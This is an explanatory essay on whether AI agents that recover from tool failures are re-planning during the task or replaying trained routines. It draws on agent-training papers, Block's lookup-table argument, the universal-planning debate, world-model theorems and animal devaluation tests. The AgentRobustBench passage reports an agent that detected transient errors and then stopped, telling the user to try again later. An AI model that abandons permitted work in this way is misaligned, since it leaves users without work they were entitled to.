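# Telling genuine online re-planning apart from trained-in recovery routines in AI agents

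## Two explanations for an agent that recovers from an error

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions and reading the results. A large language model usually chooses each action, which may be a web search, a shell command, a call to a booking system or, for a robot, an arm movement. Errors often occur during a task, such as when a server times out, a file has moved, or the model mistypes a command. Sometimes the agent finishes the task anyway. It may have noticed that its plan had failed and worked out a new one, or it may have repeated a pattern from its training data, which often contains errors followed by corrections. Both processes can produce the same observable behavior.

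*LAM SIMULATOR* (Hoang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that such agents run. A user makes a request. At each step the agent picks a tool and fills in its arguments, the tool runs, and the agent receives an observation, which might be a search result, a number or an error message. The agent then picks again, with that observation added to what it has seen. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a step limit.

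An agent's *policy* is the mapping from what it has observed so far to its next action. For a language-model agent, those observations are more or less the whole transcript of the task. The policy describes only inputs and outputs, so two agents could have the same policy on every transcript anyone has tried and still compute their actions differently. The two explanations of recovery are claims about how the agent computes its actions.

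In *online re-planning*, the agent works out a new course of action during the task, based on the goal and what it has just learned about the situation. A *recovery routine* is a learned response, such as retrying a call or swapping one tool for another, triggered by a familiar sign of failure. It does not depend on the agent working out what will now reach the goal. The ability to re-plan may also come from training, so the distinction concerns what happens during the task.

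A *failure mode* is a class of failures with a common cause, such as timeouts, renamed database fields or objects that someone has moved. A *transient failure* clears if the agent repeats the action, and a *permanent failure* does not. The *error signal* is the text, flag or observation through which a failure reaches the agent. An *explicit failure* produces an error message, while a *silent failure* (some papers say "implicit") returns a normal-looking result that is wrong.

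### One task, three faults

For example, an agent might be asked to convert €2,000 to pounds and email the result to a colleague. It plans to call an exchange-rate tool, multiply, and send the email. The rate tool fails in a different way in each of the following three cases.

- Fault 1: the tool times out once and then works.
- Fault 2: the tool is down for good, but a second tool supplies the same rate.
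- Fault 3: the tool is down for good and nothing else supplies the euro-pound rate. Other tools do supply the euro-dollar and dollar-pound rates.

The agent might use one of three mechanisms. The first, a fixed retry, sends the same request again up to some limit and then reports failure. The second is a table that lists a response for the agent to carry out for each error message. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training agents to cope with broken tools, includes such a table in an appendix. Its response to a timeout is to retry with growing pauses, its response to "404 Not Found" is to check the address and then try an alternative tool, and its response to an invalid access key is to stop and report. The third mechanism, a planner, keeps the goal and a record of what each tool can supply, and searches for any sequence of calls that still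 reaches the goal. We assume that the dead tool in faults 2 and 3 returns the "404" message.

| | Fixed retry | Table keyed on error messages | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 1: one timeout | Repeats the call and finishes | Finds "timeout", repeats the call and finishes | Judges a second try cheap, repeats the call and finishes |
| Fault 2: dead tool, equivalent exists | Repeats the call until its limit and fails | Finds "404", calls the second tool and finishes | Calls the second tool and finishes |
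| Fault 3: dead tool, no equivalent | Repeats the call until its limit and fails | Finds "404", looks for an equivalent, has none and fails | Fetches the other two rates, multiplies them and finishes |

On fault 1 all three mechanisms make the same call, so reading the log won't distinguish them. The planner should retry too, because one timeout is weak evidence that a tool has stopped working. On fault 2 the fixed retry behaves differently, but the table and the planner still act identically. Fault 3 is the only one on which all three behave differently, and only the planner finishes the task. With invented rates of 1.10 dollars to the euro and 0.80 pounds to the dollar, it computes 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88 pounds to the euro and emails the colleague a figure of £1,760.

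If someone added the row "no direct rate available, so go through the dollar" to the table, the table would pass fault 3 as well. Conversion through a third currency is a standard exercise, and a language model may well have learned it in training. Fault 3 therefore separates the two explanations only for an agent that has no stored answer to it from training, and we can't tell from the run alone whether an agent has one.

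### Between replay and search

Other mechanisms fall between the table, which replays a memorised fix word for word, and the planner, which searches from scratch. They combine some replay with some search.

Some fixed responses are templates with slots. "If a tool fails, call another tool with the same kind of output" is a fixed response, but the agent chooses the tool at run time. Vuddanti and colleagues built a slightly more flexible agent, with a bank of more than 55 example failures, each paired with a recovery action. When an error arrives, the agent finds the stored failure with the most similar error signature and carries out its recovery action. It can therefore handle an error message that isn't in the bank, which verbatim replay cannot. But the matching step compares only errors and doesn't use the task's goal. Removing that step lowered the recovery rate of their agent based on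 Gemma-3-12B from 89.7% to 61.4%. The same model with neither the training nor the bank had a recovery rate of about 24%.

General recovery habits are closer to search. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to repair its own failed work at a command line. The training examples came from a stronger model instructed to inspect the state of the machine, diagnose the failure, plan and carry out repairs, and verify the result. Such a habit contains no fix for any particular failure, so an agent that followed it on fault 3 would look over the remaining tools and might well find the route through the dollar. The learned habit would have started the process, but the agent would still have worked out the new course during the task. That run counts as online re-planning under the definitions above, which depend on how the agent chose the new course and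 not on what prompted it to look for one. It seems likely that many real recoveries are mixtures of this kind, so it is often better to ask how much of the new course the agent had to work out than whether it used a routine or a plan.

### How recoveries get into training

A *recovery trajectory* is a training example in which an agent makes or encounters an error and then corrects it. Developers have deliberately included such examples in training since well before language-model agents existed.

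The original motive comes from robotics. Behaviour cloning, the simplest way to train a robot by imitation, fits a policy to recordings of a competent supervisor. Competent supervisors rarely get into trouble, so the recordings seldom show how to get out of it. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) describes an early self-driving car that drifted towards the edge of the road and could not steer back. One remedy, a method called DAgger, lets the robot drive while the supervisor supplies the right action wherever it ends up.

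Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RaC*, use a more deliberate version of demonstrations with corrections. A person watches the robot hang a shirt. When the hanger is about to miss the collar, the person takes over, moves the arms back to a position the robot knows from earlier demonstrations, and then completes the step. Hu and colleagues call the move back a recovery segment and the completion a correction segment. They found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, and wanted far more of it. They call going back and trying again a "generic recipe". If each attempt at the collar succeeds half the time and attempts are independent, the robot succeeds within three attempts 87.5% of the time, without ever working out a different way to hang a shirt.

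Laskey and colleagues instead added small random pushes to the controls while a human supervisor steered a robot arm towards an object in a cluttered bin. The pushes sent the arm slightly off course and the supervisor had to bring it back, so the recording included a recovery. Their algorithm tunes the size of the pushes to resemble the errors the trained robot will probably make. With four human supervisors, the resulting robots did 62% better on average at grasping than robots trained by plain behaviour cloning.

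For language-model agents, a stronger model can write the recovery examples. Vuddanti and colleagues took existing records of tool use, inserted failures from seven classes and cut each record off at the point of failure. GPT-5 then wrote continuations that recover, producing more than 50,000 recovery trajectories. In a typical one, the tool might time out, and the assistant would remark that the service looks overloaded, wait, repeat the call and carry on. Similarly, Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, had GPT-4o write role-played tasks with at least two errors and fixes in each.

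Inserted errors may differ from the ones an agent makes by itself, so Xie and colleagues used the small model's own failures. After the model failed, they saved a snapshot of the machine as the model had left it, gave the snapshot to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and told it only that the previous attempt had failed. About 10,000 successful repairs remained after filtering. Most are long, and the most common length is 9 to 16 turns. Hoang and colleagues let agents explore and kept a run only if it reached the right answer and corrected any tool error in the next action. That rule selects for errors with a one-step fix, such as a wrong parameter named in the error message, which a table keyed on error messages can handle.

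The remaining route is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts each task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. RL can therefore train in recoveries that nobody wrote. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python code and rewarded it only for a correct final answer, so an attempt that crashed twice before reaching the answer received the same reward as one without errors. Under ordinary training with this reward, errors settled at roughly 10% to 15% of the tool calls in rewarded attempts, depending on the model. In one example, the trained model's code crashes while checking whether the remainder of a polynomial division is zero. The model considers several workarounds, prints the remainders directly for eight candidate values, and reaches the correct answer of 117. Shang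 and colleagues read this as human-like reflection on feedback, but a learned association between this sort of crash and "simplify the check and print the value" would produce the same log. They also regarded most tool errors as noise to remove, and their algorithm favours correct attempts with few errors, which leaves fewer recoveries for RL to reinforce.

Other developers reward recovery directly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, wanted to stop small models from repeating the same invalid call. In their method, a second model that can see the correct call writes a plausible error message for the failed one (their example is "parameter status expects value OPEN"), and the agent makes a batch of new attempts from that point. This training should make an agent good at reading informative error messages, which is useful but different from finding a way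 around an uninformative one. Xie and colleagues also branch new attempts from the agent's own failed states, and reward the ones that complete the task. Failures can also be introduced deliberately. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes RL in which up to 10% of tool calls returned a "not available" error. Lower error rates did little harm to performance on working tools, but the 10% rate clearly hurt it.

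How much RL adds is open to dispute. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) argues that an agent needs RL on complete runs to learn skills such as recovering from tool errors, because the effects of an early mistake may not show until many turns later. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) found a more limited benefit in models that learned to crop and enlarge parts of an image. RL mostly reduced the cases in which the tool spoiled an answer the model would otherwise have got right, and it brought little lasting improvement in using the tool to correct wrong answers. Correcting an answer with a tool is a different skill from recovering when a tool breaks, so this result is more a reason for caution about the first paper's claim than a refutation of it.

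*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, trained one copy of a model on recovery trajectories and another on the same quantity of successful runs from the same workflows. The score for recovering from errors rose from 19.9% to 35.2% with the recoveries, but only to 23.6% with the successful runs. We would expect the larger gain from recoveries whether training installs routines or teaches a model to stop and think again.

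A developer also can't settle the matter by reading the agent's own training set. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model not trained with RL, already produced phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" when given mathematics questions. The language of recovery can therefore predate agent training, and some of the routines may too.

### Detecting, diagnosing and choosing a new course

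To get past a failure, an agent has to detect that something went wrong, diagnose what, and choose a new course that suits the diagnosis. Vuddanti and colleagues similarly describe the ability to "detect, diagnose, and recover". A success rate does not measure these steps separately.

Detection, diagnosis and planning can each fail alone. Suppose the rate tool fails silently, returning last month's euro-pound rate with no warning. An agent with excellent planning would still email the wrong figure, because it never detected a problem. Another agent might detect the "404" in fault 3 but misdiagnose it as a misspelled currency code, then spend its remaining steps trying different spellings. Planning fails only in a third case, where the agent establishes that the tool is gone for good but doesn't think of the dollar.

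Real agents show similar splits. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) breaks down the failures of an agent that had trained only on working tools and then met transient errors. In 47% of its 808 failures, the agent detected the error but made no further call, often writing that the tool seemed to have failed and that the user should try again later. The other 53% were wrong calls, typically to the same tool with a slightly altered argument. One natural reading is that the agent mistook a fault in the tool for a fault in its own request. After RL with deliberately varied tools, total failures fell to 702 and the share with no further call fell to 34%. The share of wrong calls rose to 66%, or about 462 wrong calls compared with 428 before. The agent had become less inclined to give up, but it is much less clear whether it had become any better at choosing what to do next.

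Experimenters usually study these steps with a *perturbation*, a change they make to the goal, observations, tools or environment during a task. They compare the result with a *matched clean run*, the same task without the perturbation. If an agent cannot convert euros even when everything works, its failure to convert them under fault 3 is not evidence about its ability to recover. The usual summary figure is the *recovery rate*, the share of the failures an agent encounters that it overcomes. A run in which the agent never calls the broken tool does not count, because the agent had no failure to recover from.

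Papers define recovery rate differently. Vuddanti and colleagues divide the number of failures recovered by the number encountered. Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a run eventually succeeds, given that it hit at least one execution error. If an agent recovers from two failures but a third makes it fail the task, that run scores two out of three under the first definition and zero under the second. On a standard test of tool use over many turns, Zhang and colleagues report rates above 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 and around 20% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. The test allows up to 20 retries per error, so an agent can earn part of its score through persistence alone.

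Scoring can also favour one mechanism over the other. Vuddanti and colleagues had GPT-5 grade the runs against guidelines that list the expected recovery strategies. In one evaluation example, the task needs two online services and one is down. The expected recovery is to identify the failing service, wait until it is working again and retry. An agent that reached the goal another way would get credit only if the grader were lenient.

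### Failures outside the training data

A good routine is fast, uses little compute, and is enough for a single timeout. The difference between a routine and re-planning matters mainly when an agent meets a failure it did not train on. A routine then succeeds only if its stored response happens to fit, and nothing in the mechanism checks that response against the goal. An agent that re-plans can also fail on a new problem, because of bad information or a poor search, but it does not need a stored fix for that problem to succeed.

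Laskey and colleagues make this point precise for imitation learning. They score the mismatch between robot and supervisor at each step from 0 to 1 and add up the scores over a task of T steps. The expected total on the robot's own runs can differ from the expected total on the noisy demonstrations by at most T × √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the robot's runs stray from what the demonstrations cover. When D is close to zero, good behaviour in training carries over to the robot's own runs. But the total can never exceed T, so the bound is uninformative once D reaches 2. A kind of failure absent from the demonstrations can easily push D that high.

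Testing how an agent handles errors outside its training data requires a *held-out failure mode*, one that the developers leave out of training and use only for testing. For fault 3, that would mean removing every conversion through a third currency from the training data. A team that builds its agent on someone else's pretrained model can remove these conversions from its own examples, but usually can't remove them from the pretraining data.

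## What a recovery can and cannot prove in principle

Suppose a developer could search all of a model's pretraining data and confirm that a certain workaround appears nowhere in it. If the agent then found that workaround during a task, that would be good evidence of online re-planning, but not strict proof. The reason comes from an argument about lookup tables that predates language-model agents.

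### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that holds typed conversations. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so programmers list all the ones in which the machine's side makes sense and store them on tape. Each time the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next sentence. It responds sensibly for the whole hour, whatever the interrogator types, but Block credits it with only "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

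Someone could in principle build an agent from a lookup table. If a task has a step limit and each observation has a maximum length, the number of possible transcripts is finite. The table could then store a sensible next action for every transcript, including those in which a tool has just failed. Such an agent would recover wherever a planner recovers, without working anything out during the task. So no number of successful recoveries logically implies online re-planning.

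In a more realistic example from Block, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board. He plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence of his own ability. An agent that reproduces a recovery GPT-5 wrote for its training set is in a similar position.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's conclusion, arguing in reply that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. That dispute is partly about what "intelligence" means. But online re-planning is defined by how an agent arrives at its actions, so the table is a counterexample here whichever side is right about intelligence.

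### How large the table would have to be

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block starts from an estimate of 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. Size does matter to an experimenter, who wants to know which mechanism is at work in an actual agent that came out of a training run and fits in a computer.

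An agent with 20 tools, each of which either works or fails, can face 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations of working and failed tools. If a tool can also be down temporarily, there are 3^20 combinations, or about 3.5 billion. The right action also depends on the goal, so a table of right actions for 1,000 goals would need 1,000 times as many rows.

A table of a million rows would easily fit in a model with billions of parameters. One byte can name any of 256 actions, so the table would take up about a megabyte. With 50 tools it would take up about a petabyte, and storage would become an obstacle. Training data is a much tighter limit. *PALADIN*'s roughly 50,000 recovery trajectories would cover about 5% of the million combinations even if each covered a different one. An agent that copes with most combinations drawn at random is therefore not looking up memorised rows.

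An agent that recovers might still be doing something simpler than planning. A forum post, *what environment properties select agents for world modeling*, argues that trained models in general have too little memory for an infinite lookup table. It says that shallow pattern-matching fails where the best actions can't be "interpolated" from a small pool of stored situations and responses. That leaves open how many situations interpolation can cover. Planning researchers argued over much the same question in the late 1980s.

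### The dispute over universal plans

A classical planner takes a starting situation and a goal and produces a sequence of actions. If something moves while a robot is carrying it out, the plan may no longer fit. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed giving the planner only the goal and having it work out a reaction to each anticipated situation in advance. At run time the robot checks which situation it is in and carries out the stored reaction, so a disturbance only changes which part of the plan it uses. An observer would see flexible recovery even though all the planning had finished before the robot started.

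Matthew Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that universal plans are too big. He defined a universal plan as any function from possible situations to actions that the robot can carry out immediately. With n yes-or-no sensors there are 2^n situations, and with a basic actions there are (2^a)^(2^n) different universal plans. The circuits that could encode these plans, if built from g logic gates, can take at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) forms. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g has to grow on the order of 2^n. With a single action, the two counts are equal at about 31,000 gates for 20 sensors and about 12 trillion for 50.

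Ginsberg also adapts an example from Schoppers, who had imagined a baby wandering around, knocking over and moving a robot's blocks. Ginsberg supposes that he is trying to stack two blocks himself. He sets the first one down, and the baby moves it while he fetches the second. He puts it back, and the baby moves it again. He might then carry both blocks over together, take the second block across first, or lock the baby in the bathroom, depending on details such as whose baby it is. A recovery routine can put the block back, but the later options come from noticing that the routine keeps failing and thinking about why.

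He granted that designers can prepare responses to all the reasonably likely contingencies, and even to the "vaguely likely ones". For anything else, he concluded, one must either "expect to replan" or accept that the agent's abilities are limited to what its designers foresaw.

David Chapman (1989) replied to Ginsberg in the same issue of *AI Magazine*, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. Ginsberg thought universal plans could not handle the puzzle of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", since nine blocks allow more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Chapman answered that this counting argument applies only to arbitrary functions, in which the right action in one situation is unrelated to the right action in another, whereas real tasks have regularities that a program can exploit. The same counting argument would "prove" that vision is impossible, since the number of possible images grows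 exponentially with the number of pixels.

To demonstrate this, Chapman wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks. Its visual system keeps a handful of markers, or movable pointers into the image, and reports only what lies under them. A circuit of 152 gates moves the markers. It starts at the lowest block of the original stack, finds another block with the same label, and moves anything on top of that block onto the table. It then adds the block to the copy and moves one block up the original. Chapman ran it on a problem with 45 blocks, which has 45!, or about 10^56, configurations, and reports that it acts correctly in every one. The circuit can be so small because most differences between configurations don't affect what Blockhead has to do. For example, when it clears the blocks on top of the one it needs, it doesn't matter which blocks they are.

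Chapman says that Blockhead's visual system read the simulation's data directly instead of interpreting pixels, which made its task easier. Ginsberg had already complained that the sensors in a program by Nils Nilsson did part of the problem-solving, because they reported how much of "fruitcake" was standing. The complaint applies less to Blockhead, whose visual operations are more general. Chapman also admitted that Pengi was specific to one domain and could not recognize some kinds of novel situation, and he agreed that many tasks require making plans.

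Later work in complexity theory supported part of Ginsberg's point. Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000), in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning*, studied universal plans whose size and running time both grow only polynomially. They defined three standards of completeness and proved that such plans cannot meet even the weakest unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (1996) notes that the problem becomes trivial if either limit is removed. A plan of unlimited size can be a full lookup table, and a plan with unlimited time can search for a solution at every step. These results concern planning problems in general, so they don't rule out a small set of rules mastering one orderly domain such as block stacking.

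The counting argument therefore works against word-for-word tables but much less well against compact rules. The rule of swapping a failed tool for one with the same kind of output gives the right action in every one of the million combinations where a substitute still works, so an agent could pass a thousand such tests by applying that one rule. The experimenter therefore has to find failures on which the simple rules that the agent could plausibly have learned choose the wrong action.

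*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes reactive plans that specify an action for every situation from "caching" plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Trained routines probably resemble caching plans.

### Do capable agents have to contain a world model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the idea that an agent good enough at enough different tasks must know how its environment works. A world model here is an estimate, for each state and action, of the probability of each possible next state.

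The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, where it is possible to get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. One of the paper's examples is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works inside.

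Under these conditions, anyone who can query the policy with different goals can recover each transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

In the proof, the agent faces a series of either-or choices. Suppose a tool works 70% of the time. For each k, the agent's first action must commit it to one of two goals: either at most k of the next 20 calls succeed, or more than k do. A good agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, switching at around k = 14. An observer can therefore estimate the tool's reliability by dividing the switching point by the number of calls, which here gives 14/20, or 0.7.

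For a tool that works 90% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.14 when n = 11 and about 0.045 when n = 101. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the recovered model still shrank at roughly the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer goals. A second theorem shows that the result needs goals with several steps, because an agent that only has to get the next state right can be optimal without learning any transition probabilities.

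The theorem is weakest for rare failures, which are the events that matter for recovery. If a tool has a 0.1% chance of breaking on each call, then with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 the error bound is about 0.0047, nearly five times that probability. An agent could therefore meet the bound while behaving as if the tool never broke.

A permanent tool failure also violates the theorem's assumptions. If the state includes the tool's condition, no action leads from "broken" back to "working", so the agent can no longer reach every state from every other. If the state leaves out the tool's condition, the failure changes the transition probabilities, which the theorem assumes are fixed. Richens and colleagues distinguish generalising to new goals, which their theorem covers, from adapting to new environments.

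*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they can't fully see, provided δ is below one half. The extension relies on goals about the true state of the world. If the goals are only about what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, a silent failure satisfies the goal "receive a normal-looking result". *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav, 2026) reaches a related result about predicting observations, for optimal agents in environments that reset between episodes.

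Uneven ability is a more serious problem. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if an agent is not competent across the whole set of goals, its policy can fit an incorrect model of the environment as well as the correct one. The paper's guarantee covers only transitions on which the agent is close to optimal. If an agent is excellent with working tools but erratic with broken ones, the guarantee would not cover the broken ones.

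Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent consults its world model when something goes wrong, because the theorem is about the information in a policy, not how the agent computes its actions. A finite table that stores the best action for each goal, state and stage of progress meets all the conditions, and the procedure would extract an accurate world model from it. Yet an agent using that table only looks up rows at run time. Richens and colleagues write that they prove the existence of a world model in the policy, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)".

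In Cifuentes's proof, one optimal policy for the goals makes an informed choice on its first action and then moves at random, ignoring everything it observes. This is still optimal because the goals have no deadline. The first action reveals knowledge of the world that the policy doesn't use afterwards. To find out whether an agent uses its knowledge, an experimenter has to change something the agent knows about and see whether its actions change to match, as revaluation tests do with animals.

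### Weighing a test by its likelihood ratio

A test that falls short of strict proof can still make re-planning more or less probable. The strength of the evidence depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the result if the agent re-plans divided by the probability of that result if it follows a routine. Multiplying the odds of re-planning before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

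The percentages in the following table are invented for illustration. The easy test might be a single timeout, and the hard test might be a dead tool with no direct substitute. The last column shows the probability that the agent re-plans, for an experimenter who started at 50%.

| Result | If the agent re-plans | If it follows a routine | Likelihood ratio | Probability of re-planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
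| Easy test, recovers | 90% | 85% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Easy test, fails | 10% | 15% | 0.67 | 40% |
| Hard test, recovers | 70% | 10% | 7 | 88% |
| Hard test, fails | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 25% |

A success on the easy test is almost no evidence of re-planning, because both kinds of agent do well on it. The hard test is much more informative, even though the re-planner does worse on it than on the easy one. A high recovery rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a benchmark can detect re-planning. The conclusion also depends on the experimenter's initial belief, since someone who thought it 10% likely that the agent was a re-planner would raise that to only about 44% after a success on the hard test.

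The routine's success rate is the most uncertain number in the calculation. If the workaround was common in the pretraining data, a routine might succeed 60% of the time instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio would then drop from 7 to about 1.2, and a success would raise the experimenter's confidence in re-planning from 50% to only 54%. This is why it matters whether a held-out failure mode was really absent from training.

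Repeating the same test may add little evidence. Suppose the 10% means that one routine in ten includes the right fix, and the 70% means that seven re-planners in ten can solve the problem. An agent that can recover once can then recover every time, so ten successes on the same failure are no stronger evidence than one. If the agent recovered from two unrelated failures, each with a likelihood ratio of 7, the combined ratio would be 49, which would raise the probability that it is re-planning from 50% to 98%.

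A failed recovery is evidence against re-planning, but usually not conclusive, because real planners sometimes fail too. In the hard test above, a failure still leaves a 25% chance that the agent re-plans. How the agent fails can be more informative. Suppose that 5% of all re-planners' runs on the hard test end with the agent repeating the dead call until it hits the step limit, compared with 60% of routine-followers' runs. An experimenter who started at even odds and saw this would lower the chance that the agent re-plans to about 8%. If the agent instead tried a new route that failed, the figures might be 25% and 30%, and the chance would be about 45%.

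### The objection that re-planning is learned too

One might object to the contrast between routines and re-planning on the grounds that a language model learned everything it can do, so what looks like re-planning is just a more elaborate trained routine.

Block considered and rejected a similar objection to his argument, that the intelligence of any machine really belongs to its programmers. He argued that if programmers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own, just as a person's intelligence is their own even if their parents worked hard to produce it. The conversation machine is different because a programmer had already thought of each reply, so the credit for a clever pun goes to whoever on the team came up with it. Training can likewise give an agent a general way of finding recoveries without giving it the particular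 recovery it needs.

The usual reply to the objection is that an agent's response must depend, at run time, on its goal and on the changed situation, wherever the ability came from. A table keyed on error messages doesn't meet this condition, because it gives the same response to the same message whatever the agent's goal is. Blockhead meets only the second part of the condition. It responds to whatever arrangement of blocks it finds, but its circuit fixes the goal of copying the rightmost stack. Chapman would have had to change the program to get the blocks in reverse order.

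Learned planning is a harder test of the reply. A neural network might learn to search, so that when a tool fails, it internally tries out several sequences of calls and chooses one that reaches the goal. Its response depends on the goal and the situation, so it correctly counts as re-planning under the reply, even though the network learned to do it.

Developers could run an ordinary planner on millions of failures and train a second network to output the planner's next action directly, with no search. If the goal or the set of working tools changed, this network's action would change too, usually correctly, at least in cases similar to its training examples. It would also pass the test of run-time dependence, as would a large enough lookup table with a column for the goal and a column for each tool.

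The reply therefore answers the objection, because it shows that a learned ability can still respond to the goal and the situation at run time. An agent that re-plans must respond in this way, but this doesn't fully define re-planning, because an agent can do the same using answers that a planner worked out before the task began.

An experimenter could look for the difference in at least two ways. One is to test combinations of goal and failure far from anything in training, where the direct network should start to fail sooner than the searching one. The other is to vary how much computation the network has before it acts, following Ginsberg's remark that the mark of cognitive behaviour is the ability to do better by making more mental effort. A searching network should improve with more computation, whereas the direct network gives the same answer however long it has. The experimenter would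 need to keep the number of tool calls fixed, because extra calls also help an agent that simply retries.

Nilsson suggested that one of the stored answers in a universal plan could be "plan", so that the agent starts planning when it reaches a situation with no other stored answer. The general recovery habit that *ReTerm* trains into a model may work in much the same way.

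## Tests for planning in animals and reinforcement-learning agents

The same problem arose in experiments with rats. A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects the food and wants it, which psychologists call goal-directed action, or it may press out of habit, because past rewards have strengthened its tendency to press when it sees the lever. The rat presses and eats in both cases, so observing this behavior isn't enough to tell them apart.

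Researchers in reinforcement learning make a similar distinction. A *model-based* method learns what each action leads to and uses that to work out the best action. A *model-free* method stores only how rewarding each action has been so far. Stored values are quick to use, but if an action's later consequences change, the values usually update only after the agent has taken the action again and experienced those consequences. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) point out in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* that both kinds of method should behave alike in most laboratory tasks, so telling them apart requires a specially arranged change.

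### Outcome devaluation

In the classic test, researchers train an animal to perform an action for a reward, devalue the reward in a different setting, and then check whether the animal still performs the action. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food regardless of whether they pressed. They then paired one of the foods with illness induced by lithium chloride, so that the experimental group came to dislike the food it had worked for and the control group came to dislike the free food. The rats then got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything (an extinction test). The experimental group pressed less than the control group.

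No rat had ever pressed the lever and received a food it disliked. To press less, the experimental rats had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad. A stored value for pressing includes neither fact, so if the rats had acted purely from habit, both groups would have pressed equally.

The rats received no food during the test because food would have acted as feedback: the experimental rats would have got food they now disliked after each press, which would have weakened even a habit. Both groups therefore had the same experience, and any general loss of interest would have affected them equally. Both groups had also been ill, so feeling unwell can't explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

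A rat can also fail such a test for lack of information. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, rats learned to press a lever for pellets while hungry and took the extinction test when less hungry. They pressed less only if they had already eaten the pellets in the less hungry state. Otherwise, they apparently hadn't learned that the pellets were now worth less to them. The size of the effect also depended on how much lever training they had received. Summarising the wider literature, Akam and colleagues similarly say that actions that start out goal-directed can become insensitive to devaluation after long training.

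### The two-step task

Devaluation is a one-shot test, whereas the task in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) tests for something similar on every trial. A person first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and option B does the reverse. In each state the person chooses again and may win money. The chances of winning drift slowly, so the person must keep learning.

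Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose someone chooses A, reaches *b* by a rare transition, and wins. A simple habit makes A more attractive because A came before a win, whereas a planner should be more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to *b*.

In an invented example that simplifies the task to one action per state, both states start with a value of 0.5, and the win raises *b* to 0.75. The planner then values A at 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575 and B at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. The simple habit instead raises the value of A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5.

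Daw and colleagues tested 17 people on 201 trials each and found that both habit and planning influenced their choices. People were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, as they would from habit, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would if they were planning. In the individual estimates, 14 people showed the habit effect and 10 showed the planning effect, including 7 who showed both. When the researchers fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free (habit) and 39% model-based (planning).

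The evidence for planning in this task comes entirely from the pattern of choices, because planners and habit-based agents win about equally often. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a habit-based agent won on 55.8% of trials and a planner on 55.7%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found that planning brings no advantage on this task.

### Habits that produce the planner's pattern

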